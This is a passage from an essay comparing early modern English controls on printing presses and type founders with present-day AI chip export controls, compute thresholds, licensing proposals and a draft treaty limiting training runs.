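It is much less clear how long anyone obeyed the rules. Reed thought that officials probably enforced them for the first few years, and that the trade then treated them with contempt. The printer John McCreery complained in verse, "Now register'd—now ticketed we move", so the law was at least a nuisance at first. In 1839 Parliament passed a law to stop some prosecutions under the 1799 Act that were already under way. In 1846 it let only the government's law officers sue for the Act's fines, where previously an informer could claim half.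 Parts of the Act were therefore still causing trouble forty years on, but the prosecutions may not have involved the equipment register, because the Act also imposed other duties on printers.

Parliament kept some of those other duties in 1869. A printer still had to put his name and address on what he published, keep a copy of each paper he printed for pay, and write his customer's name on it. For six months, a magistrate could demand to see that copy. Officials no longer tracked the presses, but they could still trace a pamphlet to the person who ordered it.

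### American export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on AI chips. A seller must get a licence before shipping a controlled chip, and must refuse the order if BIS denies the licence. Sellers must also investigate suspicious orders, since a company that ignores obvious warning signs can be liable for what happens to the goods. Deliberate violations can bring up to twenty years in prison. BIS also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, so the rules can cover many chips made outside the United States, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan.

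In October 2022, BIS imposed controls on chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing-power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on a common scale. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Fast links matter most when thousands of chips train one model, so this limit was a way to single out chips suited to large clusters.

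Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally export the A800 because the control applied only to chips that reached both limits.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the rule. BIS also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting round the rule by linking many small, efficient chips. It required licences for many more countries, and for companies with headquarters in China wherever they took delivery. For some less powerful chips, a seller could notify BIS 25 days before shipping and go ahead unless BIS objected. This is the closest American equivalent to the notice that English founders gave, although BIS, unlike the wardens,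 could stop the sale.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the limits. It scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the lower limits began, and its density was low enough to avoid the others. But its memory was very fast, which matters a great deal for inference because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each piece of an answer. Although the H20 was poor for training, it was good for inference, and BIS's score did not measure inference performance.

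Controls on manufacturing tools developed alongside these. In 2022, BIS restricted American equipment and expertise for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for processors meant the 14- or 16-nanometre class and below. Those restrictions left out foreign toolmakers, but Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licensing rules in 2023. The Dutch rules covered some of ASML's older lithography machines as well as EUV. In December 2024, BIS added more types of equipment and also controlled high-bandwidth memory stacks that moved more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area.

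In January 2025, a few months after analysts found TSMC-made silicon inside a Huawei AI processor, BIS required chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor they made for an outside customer was a controlled AI chip. A manufacturer could overcome the presumption if, for example, the customer was on an approved list or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A manufacturer usually has the customer's design but may not know who will end up with the chips, just as a type founder might not have known who would borrow the type he sold.

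The Biden administration also issued its AI Diffusion rule that month, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost any country. Close allies would have had wide exemptions, and most other countries would have faced limits on the computing power they could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

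American policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. In July it said it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent.

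BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for such chips to China, but it now agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both limits. The seller must show that American customers will not go short, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and limit the total computing power of the chips it sends to China to half that of the same product sold in the United States. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.

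Under the January rule, a seller of H200s still needs a licence, which BIS can deny, and must refuse the sale without one. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business they owned by half or more, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. In November, it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

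Nearly every revision up to 2025 followed from a seller, buyer or manufacturer getting around the previous one, legally or illegally. The technical measure stayed much the same in the reversals of 2025 and 2026, which the government made because it changed its mind about how much China should be able to buy.

### Buyers at home and buyers abroad

If a founder reported an order from a man who was not allowed to print, the Stationers' wardens could act on the report because the founder, his customer and the wardens all lived under one king. They often lived in the same city too, so the wardens could visit the man that afternoon. Parliament could not give orders to a founder in Amsterdam, so for imported type it placed the duty on the English importer and the English buyer.

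American officials can inspect some chip shipments in China after delivery, but only with the Chinese government's cooperation. If they learned afterwards that a Chinese company had received 10,000 chips, they could do little about it. They therefore have to decide before the chips leave whether to allow the export, which is why the United States uses a licence where England used a notice.

Within the United States, an ordinary company can buy as many AI chips as it can afford, and no general rule requires Nvidia to report the sale. A London type founder in 1662 had to report even a sale of a few pounds of type to his neighbour. The rules differ because the English government feared its own subjects, while American export controls are meant to protect against foreign armies and competitors, not to catch an American developer who builds something dangerous.

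### Customer checks by cloud providers

Foreign customers can also rent American chips from cloud providers. BIS has generally not treated this as an export of the chip, so a Chinese company that could not buy an A100 could often still use one.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's January 2024 proposal would have had providers collect names, addresses and payment details, and report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. By early 2026 the department had not finalized the proposal, so it was not binding.

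Existing law covers some cases. In May 2025, BIS warned providers that they may need a licence if they know that a customer based in China will use their chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Providers who ask few questions will seldom know this, so the requirement will seldom apply to them. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring remote use under export-control law, but the bill also needed the Senate's approval.

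The landlords of 1637 were in much the same position as cloud providers. They sold no equipment and only rented out the room where someone else used it, but the Star Chamber still made them report their tenants. A cloud provider can see more than a landlord could, since it can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It can also cut off the customer's access, so a report on a foreign renter has a practical value that a report on a foreign buyer lacks.

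### Chips that report their location

Some American legislators want chips to provide the location information that officials lose once a shipment leaves. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination.

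One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is probably under 1,000 kilometres.

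A fast reply can prove roughly where a chip is, but a slow one may come from a smuggled chip or from a bad connection in Malaysia, and a chip that its owner has disconnected sends no reply. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine. It would give BIS a list of chips to ask about, which is more than it has now, but someone would still have to inspect them in person.

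These checks were not compulsory by early 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring them, and Nvidia said in December that it had built optional software that could help customers track their chips. The idea had already caused Nvidia trouble in China, where the internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, citing the American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Some buyers of type also disliked founders' reports to the Stationers, but the type itself transmitted no information about them.

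### Whether refusal speeds up substitutes

The first argument for refusing sales is that if China cannot yet make enough good chips, each one the United States withholds leaves a Chinese developer with less computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Because he had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, his remark is good evidence that the controls hurt, though it does not show how much they slowed DeepSeek's research.

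Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes the opposite case. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and called the controls a failure. Chinese chipmakers now have customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers write software for Chinese chips and report faults in them. Nvidia loses revenue that could pay for research. Nvidia stood to gain billions from looser rules, but the mechanism Huang describes is plausible.

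His figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. Nvidia's share would fall under any effective ban, even if Chinese companies ended up with far fewer chips in total. China also wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, and set up a large national investment fund for it in 2014. When the United States agreed to sell the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The controls therefore cannot be the only reason for China's effort to replace American chips, though they probably did make private Chinese companies more willing to join it.

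The argument also applies less well to tools than to chips. A Chinese cloud company that cannot buy from Nvidia can order from Huawei, and the order helps Huawei to improve. But Huawei's manufacturer needs lithography machines, and a substitute for those is much further off. A government that blocked chip sales but freely allowed sales of the machines would help Huawei replace the chips it had withheld. Restricting both slows substitution but does not make it less attractive.

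English notice duties gave lawful printers no reason to look for another supplier, because a printer who wanted Dutch type could have it as long as he told the wardens. Only people with something to hide gained from finding a supplier who would keep quiet.

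## Limits on operators and on capacity

The Stationers' wardens could learn from the founders' reports who had bought type, but to act on this they also needed rules about who could own printing equipment and how much.

A government can restrict operators to a closed list, which keeps out everyone else, however skilled or honest, until a place falls vacant. It can also cap the equipment each operator owns, or set a size threshold, which leaves everyone free to operate but imposes extra duties on those above it. The Star Chamber and Parliament used a closed list and a cap to control printing. Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds for AI, although some researchers want rules closer to the old limits on presses.

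### Twenty master printers

In clause 15 of the 1637 decree, as Rushworth gives it, the Star Chamber named twenty master printers. When one of them died or lost his place, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London, together with six other members of the High Commission, chose his successor. They filled vacancies among type founders the same way. The king's printers and the university printers did not count towards the twenty.

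The judges claimed the limit applied "as formerly so now", but *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (Deazley, 2008) treats the limits on master printers and presses as additions to the decree of 1586. The judges may have been thinking of the earlier ban on new presses, which was to last until the number had fallen.

Anyone outside the permitted group who set up a press, worked at one or set type for one faced the pillory and a whipping through the City of London. The judges fixed this punishment in advance, regardless of what was printed, but left the punishment for printing a seditious book to be decided case by case.

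The twenty men on the list gained protection from new competitors. Deazley quotes the historian Joseph Loewenstein, who thought all but two of the decree's provisions served the London stationers' monopolies, and Cyprian Blagden, who thought the Stationers' Company had promoted the decree for its members' benefit. In return, the government got more supervision of printing. Journeymen benefited much less, since a man who had learned the trade could open his own printing house only if one of the twenty died, retired or committed an offence.

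### Forty to sixty presses

Clause 17 allowed each master printer two presses, or three if he had served as master or upper warden of his company. The archbishop or the bishop could temporarily allow more for a great public need. A printer who exceeded his limit permanently lost the right to keep any press.

The twenty could lawfully have 40 presses between them, plus one for each of them who had been master or upper warden of the Company. The limit was therefore between 40 and 60, and probably nearer 40, because booksellers and binders also belonged to the Company and could compete for the same offices.

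Either figure is close to London's total in 1583, when 23 printers had 53 presses. A total of 40 would have been about a quarter lower, though the 1583 count may include the Queen's Printer, whose successors were outside the cap. The cap did more to stop any one printer from growing large than to reduce the total. Printers had averaged 2.3 presses each in 1583, so some must have had at least three. After 1637 a successful printer who reached his limit had to turn work away, and some of it would have gone to colleagues who might otherwise have lacked work and printed something illegal. The judges did not give this as their reason, but it fits their concern with unemployed printers.

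The judges evidently expected to find surplus presses, since they also ordered the Company to report how many each master had so that the archbishop or the bishop could get rid of the extra ones.

### Bonds, apprentices and journeymen

Each printer on the list had ten days to sign a £300 bond against unlicensed printing, as Parliament would require again in 1662. This was a large sum for a printing house, about ten times what Henry Woodfall charged a century later to print more than 3,000 copies of Pope. The printer also had to find sureties, people who promised to pay if he did not and so had a reason to care what he printed.

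A printer's rank determined how many apprentices he could have. A former master or upper warden of the Company could have three at once, a liveryman (a senior member) two, and an ordinary member one. The judges expected evasion and barred printers from taking extra apprentices through partnerships. A printer whose apprentice ran away could not replace him until the Company had permanently removed the runaway's name from its books.

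A rough calculation shows why the trade had more trained men than places for masters. Twenty masters could have between 20 and 60 apprentices. If each apprentice served seven years, between three and nine new journeymen would enter the trade every year. If masters kept their places for twenty years on average, only one place a year would fall vacant. Most journeymen could therefore expect to work for wages all their lives, if they could find work at all. University printers added to the supply because they could take as many apprentices as they liked, although they had to employ their own journeymen and not send them to London for work.

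The judges, like Parliament later, blamed "a great part of the secret Printing in Corners" on journeymen without regular work. Clause 20 therefore set up something like a labour exchange. A journeyman of good behaviour who needed a job went to the master and wardens of the Company. They had to go with him to his old master, and then to other printers if necessary, to offer his services. Every master printer had to take one such man, even if he and his apprentices could do all the work themselves. A warden who refused to help could go to prison, and so could a journeyman who refused a job.

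The reasoning was sound, because a man whose press officials had taken still knew how to print, and a skilled man without wages was the most likely person to print for whoever would pay. But the limit on masters helped create the unemployment that clause 20 was meant to relieve, and the clause made lawful printers pay wages to men they did not need.

Parliament kept the idea in 1662 in simpler form. Under the Act, as published on British History Online, a journeyman could apply directly to any master printer, who had to hire him or pay £5, half of it to the informer. A journeyman who turned down work faced at least three months in jail. But, as with founders, a master who already had one journeyman could refuse another. With twenty masters, the rule would have guaranteed twenty jobs, while there were 140 working printers in and around London in 1666, according to the Victoria County History.

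### The return to twenty after 1662

London had more than twenty master printers by 1662. Parliament let them stay in business but ruled that nobody else could become a master printer until their number had fallen to twenty "by death or otherwise". After that, the archbishop and the bishop would fill vacancies to keep the number at twenty. The king's printers and the university printers were again exempt from the limit.

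This was gentler than the method of 1637, because nobody lost his living overnight and the government avoided creating ruined printers who still owned presses. It was also slow. A trade with forty masters that lost two a year would have needed ten years to reach twenty, but Parliament had at first passed the Act for only two years. Every surplus master could keep two presses, or three if he had held office, so the lawful total of presses would stay above the old range until enough of these masters had died.

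Parliament also made exceptions. John Streater, a stationer, could go on printing "as if this Act had never beene made". The Act doesn't explain why. York could have a press if the proper licensers approved its books, with the Archbishop of York responsible for divinity. The press could not print Bibles or anything that belonged to the Stationers' Company or its members. The ban on printing the Company's and its members' works protected the London trade's property but did nothing for public order.

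### How training compute is counted

An inspector could count presses to check whether a printer had kept within his limit. Computation leaves no evidence that is as easy to check, so once a training run has finished, someone has to work out how many operations it took.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can do this from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

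C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U is the fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half the peak speed, that comes to about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

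The other method uses the size of the model and of its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the chips use about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore used about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only the active parameters.

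The operation count also depends on what the developer includes. For the largest models, the Commission wants developers to count the computation used to generate private artificial training data, even data they throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose answers they used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can thus gain a good deal from a larger one without its count including the operations used to train the larger model.

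A limit of two presses allowed no margin of error, but developers' estimates of the compute they use need only be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reported 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in good faith could have used slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup>, the most important compute threshold in European law.

### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations require

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Completing 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would therefore take roughly 29,000 chips.

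Measurements from training runs suggest that the assumed speed is reasonable, if a little low. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, reports an average of 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, 56 per cent of the peak. At that speed, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 21,000 chips 100 days. But training one of the study's models from start to finish took under 16,000 chip-hours, or about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and developers usually find it harder to keep tens of thousands of chips busy than a few.

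Newer chips have much higher peak speeds, but developers do not always manage to use the extra speed. Beam's developers trained on Nvidia B300 chips, which have a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. They reached 21 per cent of that peak (about 470 trillion) when training was running steadily, and 18 per cent (about 405 trillion) once they included the slow periods after restarts. At those rates, a 100-day run would need between 24,000 and 29,000 of these chips. At 40 per cent, it would need only about 13,000, so 29,000 is near the top of the likely range for late 2026.

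Time and chips are interchangeable in this calculation. A developer with half as many chips can reach the same total in 200 days. A cap on equipment, such as the limit on presses, restricts how fast someone can work, while a training threshold applies to the total amount of work, so a developer willing to wait can exceed the threshold with a fairly small cluster.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

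The European Union has the most developed rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP normally counts as a general-purpose model if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

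The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market or public safety. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers are not exempt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

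The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a hardware threshold in addition to its training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the hardware threshold as 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, combined with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed would take about 101,000 H100 chips running at their peak. A developer could have carried out a reportable training run in 100 days on 29,000 chips, less than a third of the number that made a cluster reportable.

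Some states have passed laws since the federal order ended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers above it must publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. The United Kingdom has no binding threshold, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

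| Training compute | Law | Status in late 2026 | Main duties | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act (Commission guidelines) | In force | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 29 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | In force | Notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 2,900 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California | In force | Published safety information, incident reports | 29,000 |
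| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Notice, safety test results | 29,000 |

None of these laws limits how many companies can train large models or how many chips each can own. A developer that plans a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in Europe has to notify the Commission but does not need its permission to begin. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a model's risks or take it off the market, but it would do this after examining that particular model. A London printer in 1637 had to be on the list before he could print anything.

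Thresholds of this kind are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American labour law and explains that thresholds let regulators concentrate on the few organisations that most need attention. It also describes SB 1047, a vetoed California bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Because $100 million buys more computation as chips become cheaper, a fixed cost threshold would gradually exempt larger training runs, while a fixed threshold in FLOP would not.

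*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models covered by any fixed FLOP threshold will rise by a larger amount each year. Regulators could end up with more models than they can examine. The limit on master printers would have had the opposite effect as the trade grew, shutting out more people as more sought a fixed number of places. The Commission has a duty to adjust its threshold when technology changes, but Parliament included no such duty in the 1662 Act.

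### Licences for training

Some proposals would require developers to get a licence before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept government oversight may train the most advanced systems, and suggests that scrutiny begin at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Governments could make access to the newest chips depend on joining the scheme. Chip suppliers would then have to refuse to sell them to developers outside it, which would make the licence much harder to ignore.

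A licence is less restrictive than a closed list, because any company that meets the conditions can get one. In practice there might be just as few licence holders, because cost would limit their number as the Star Chamber's decrees limited the number of printers. According to the proposal, only a few companies are likely to be capable of such training runs, and each of them only once or twice a year. The danger is that established companies could help to write the conditions, as the Stationers apparently did in 1637, and make them hard for newcomers to meet.

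*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would accept a licensing system for AI. It considers requiring approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it to customers online. It draws on the approval of aircraft designs, the staged testing of medicines, and the separate permits that a nuclear plant needs for construction and operation.

The constitutional difficulty is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, such as the licensing of books under the 1662 Act. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They expect courts to treat a rule on releasing models as an administrative form of prior restraint, which the government can use if it gives developers fair procedures.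 Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend.

The case law leaves some doubt about whether software is speech. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed with him that the software was a form of speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. Later judges have considered how far a given program expresses ideas and how far it only performs a function.

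Mark and Scher treat hardware as outside the First Amendment. Licensing chip purchases would therefore raise fewer constitutional problems for the US government than licensing model releases, even if the two had similar effects on a developer who needed both licenses. They also think that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run an approval system, and they worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI.

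### A treaty limit on unregistered clusters

The proposal closest to the old limits on presses is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction.

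Under the draft, governments would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a total the 29,000-chip cluster in the example above would reach in a day. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site at the data centre. The developer would have to submit all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. This part of the treaty resembles the licensing of manuscripts more than the counting of presses.

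The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Each government would have 120 days to move its clusters into such facilities and list them in a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. People could keep smaller sets of chips elsewhere, as long as they did not link them to get around the limit. The Star Chamber anticipated a similar evasion when it barred printers from taking extra apprentices through partnerships.

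Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long training on them would take. Someone with an unregistered cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level at which runs are banned. These estimates assume that the chips achieve half their peak speed and work on 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the earlier example. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

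The draft treaty would not cap the number of developers or the size of a registered cluster, so a company could keep a data centre with 100,000 chips and use it to run existing models. This is looser than the decree of 1637, under which no printer could have a fourth press without special leave. The treaty is much stricter about use, because it would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP except for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars that its technical body judged safe. Under the decree, a master printer could get a licence for a book of any length.

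By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that level, so the treaty would have set the industry back. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap existing warships. They also want to restrict research into better training methods, since developers could otherwise keep improving their models within the compute limits. They estimate that between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. The Star Chamber used a simpler method for skilled men, which was to find them jobs under a master printer.

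Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was willing to sign such a treaty in 2025. They also admit that governments could misuse the powers the treaty would give them, but think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny.

### Compute as a measure of risk

All these rules treat a large training run as more dangerous than a small one. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended that assumption in a limited form, arguing that compute thresholds work well as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* accepts their case because training compute tends to rise with a model's abilities and is easier to measure than the other inputs.

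*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, compares three levels at which the filter could be set. A threshold above the largest existing models covers only systems whose new abilities are hard to predict. One at the level of the largest models may come too late, because some of them may already be dangerous. One below that level is the most cautious, but it burdens developers whose models pose little risk.

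Sara Hooker disagreed in 2024. According to Ansari, she called compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. She also pointed out that people can improve a finished model's performance by changing how they run it, which a count of training operations does not reflect.

Ansari describes four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to stay under a compute threshold: further training a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more computation when the model runs. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by requiring developers who build on existing weights to count the compute used to train them. But extra computation when the model runs adds nothing to the training total. Ansari suggests, as an illustration and not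 a measurement, that it might let a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP match one that would otherwise need 10<sup>26</sup>. None of the thresholds he reviews counts computation after training, which leaves a gap in the law. Progress in training methods also weakens a fixed threshold.

Even if Hooker is right that the relationship is weak, compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Scher and colleagues would rather base limits on what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this in advance, so they use compute as a substitute. Anyone who rejects compute as a measure has to find another that works before the model exists, or accept that officials will act only afterwards.

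A size threshold would not have helped seventeenth-century officials, because the danger of a pamphlet did not depend on the size of the printing house. A man with one press could print a thousand copies of a libel in a few days, so the rules had to cover even the smallest printers. Compute thresholds for AI make sense only if small training runs are mostly harmless. If that stopped being true, regulators would have to watch small operators too, as the Stationers' wardens did.

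Most of the recent work that Ansari reviews, including work by supporters of thresholds, uses compute to choose which models to examine, not to judge them. He agrees, and calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. European law already partly does this. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute can try to persuade the European Commission that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also impose the duties that apply above the threshold on a model below it, if that model is among the most capable.

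## Finding unlicensed presses and undeclared chips

Limits on equipment deter only those who think they may be caught. A master printer in 1637 had a shop, a trade and a £300 bond to lose, and searchers knew where he worked. A man with a secret press had already accepted the risk of being caught, and officials couldn't count his press until they found it.

### Signs of a hidden press

A hand press was heavy and noisy, and moving one any distance took a cart. Two pressmen could print about 250 sheets an hour on one side, so a thousand copies of a one-sheet pamphlet took them about eight hours. Someone then had to hang up the damp sheets to dry. Neighbours could notice all this, but only briefly, because a printer might have nothing illegal in the house two days after finishing a libel.

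The pamphlets lasted longer as evidence. Type became chipped and bent with use, and a stationer who knew another man's type could sometimes recognise it on the page. Clause 8 of the Star Chamber's 1637 decree, as Rushworth gives it, required printers to put their own name and the author's on everything they printed, so a pamphlet without a printer's name was suspicious before anybody read it. If officials could find the press and type that had produced it, they could destroy them.

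Besides the author, a secret press also needed people to set the type, pull the press, fetch paper, stitch the sheets and carry the copies to buyers, and any of them could have revealed the operation.

### The Marprelate press, 1588–89

In October 1588, two years after the Star Chamber barred new presses, a pamphlet mocking the English bishops appeared under the name Martin Marprelate. Six more followed within a year. The writers wanted a church without bishops and argued for one with jokes and personal insults. Historians usually credit much of the writing to Job Throkmorton, a Warwickshire gentleman. John Penry, a Welsh preacher, managed the printing.

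Their first printer was Robert Waldegrave. The Stationers' wardens had raided his London shop in April 1588 over another attack on the bishops, and then destroyed his press. He reportedly carried some type away under his cloak, and he was printing again within six months.

Penry set up a press in East Molesey, Surrey, at the country house of Elizabeth Crane, a sympathetic widow. Waldegrave printed the first tract there. By November officials were questioning people in nearby Kingston, but the press had left for Sir Richard Knightley's home, Fawsley Hall in Northamptonshire, where Waldegrave printed the second tract. In January 1589 the press reached the Coventry house of Knightley's nephew, John Hales. That month the authorities searched Penry's house in Northampton and took papers, but the press was thirty miles away. The queen issued a proclamation against the tracts in February. Waldegrave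 printed two more in Coventry, the second in March.

He gave up that spring and later became the King's Printer in Scotland. John Hodgkins replaced him and brought two assistants. In July they printed two tracts at Wolston Priory, near Coventry, where Roger Wigston and his wife sheltered them. Hodgkins then took printing equipment north to Lancashire. While his men were unloading the cart at Warrington, some type fell out in front of onlookers, and Hodgkins told them it was shot. A few days later, on 14 August, the Earl of Derby's men arrested all three at work near Manchester. It is uncertain whether the spilled type led the earl's men to them.

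The search had taken ten months and had still missed equipment that Hodgkins had left in Warwickshire, which Penry's group used to produce a seventh tract in September. Investigators learned most of the story in October, when Henry Sharpe, a Northampton bookbinder who had stitched some of the tracts, told them where the press had been and who had sheltered it. The Star Chamber fined the hosts heavily in 1590, including £2,000 for Knightley. Penry escaped to Scotland but returned, and the government hanged him in 1593 for other writings.

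The Stationers' wardens could search printing houses in London, but this press stood in the country houses of people with no connection to the trade. The men who finally caught Hodgkins worked for a local nobleman. The equipment was easiest to notice while it was being moved by road. The investigators learned more from one frightened bookbinder than from months of searching.

### Search powers in 1637 and 1662

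Clause 25 of the 1637 decree was meant for "the better discovery of Printing in Corners without Licence". It let the Company's master and wardens search any house or shop whenever they chose. The archbishop or the Bishop of London could also appoint two licensed master printers to search. The searchers needed no grounds for suspicion. They could look at what was on the press, demand to see the licence, seize unlicensed sheets and bring the offenders before the archbishop or the bishop. Under clause 26 they could also take any book they merely suspected of attacking the Church or the government.

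Printers made capable inspectors because they could read a page of type backwards and judge from the state of a workshop what work had been done there. They also had a commercial interest in closing down competitors.

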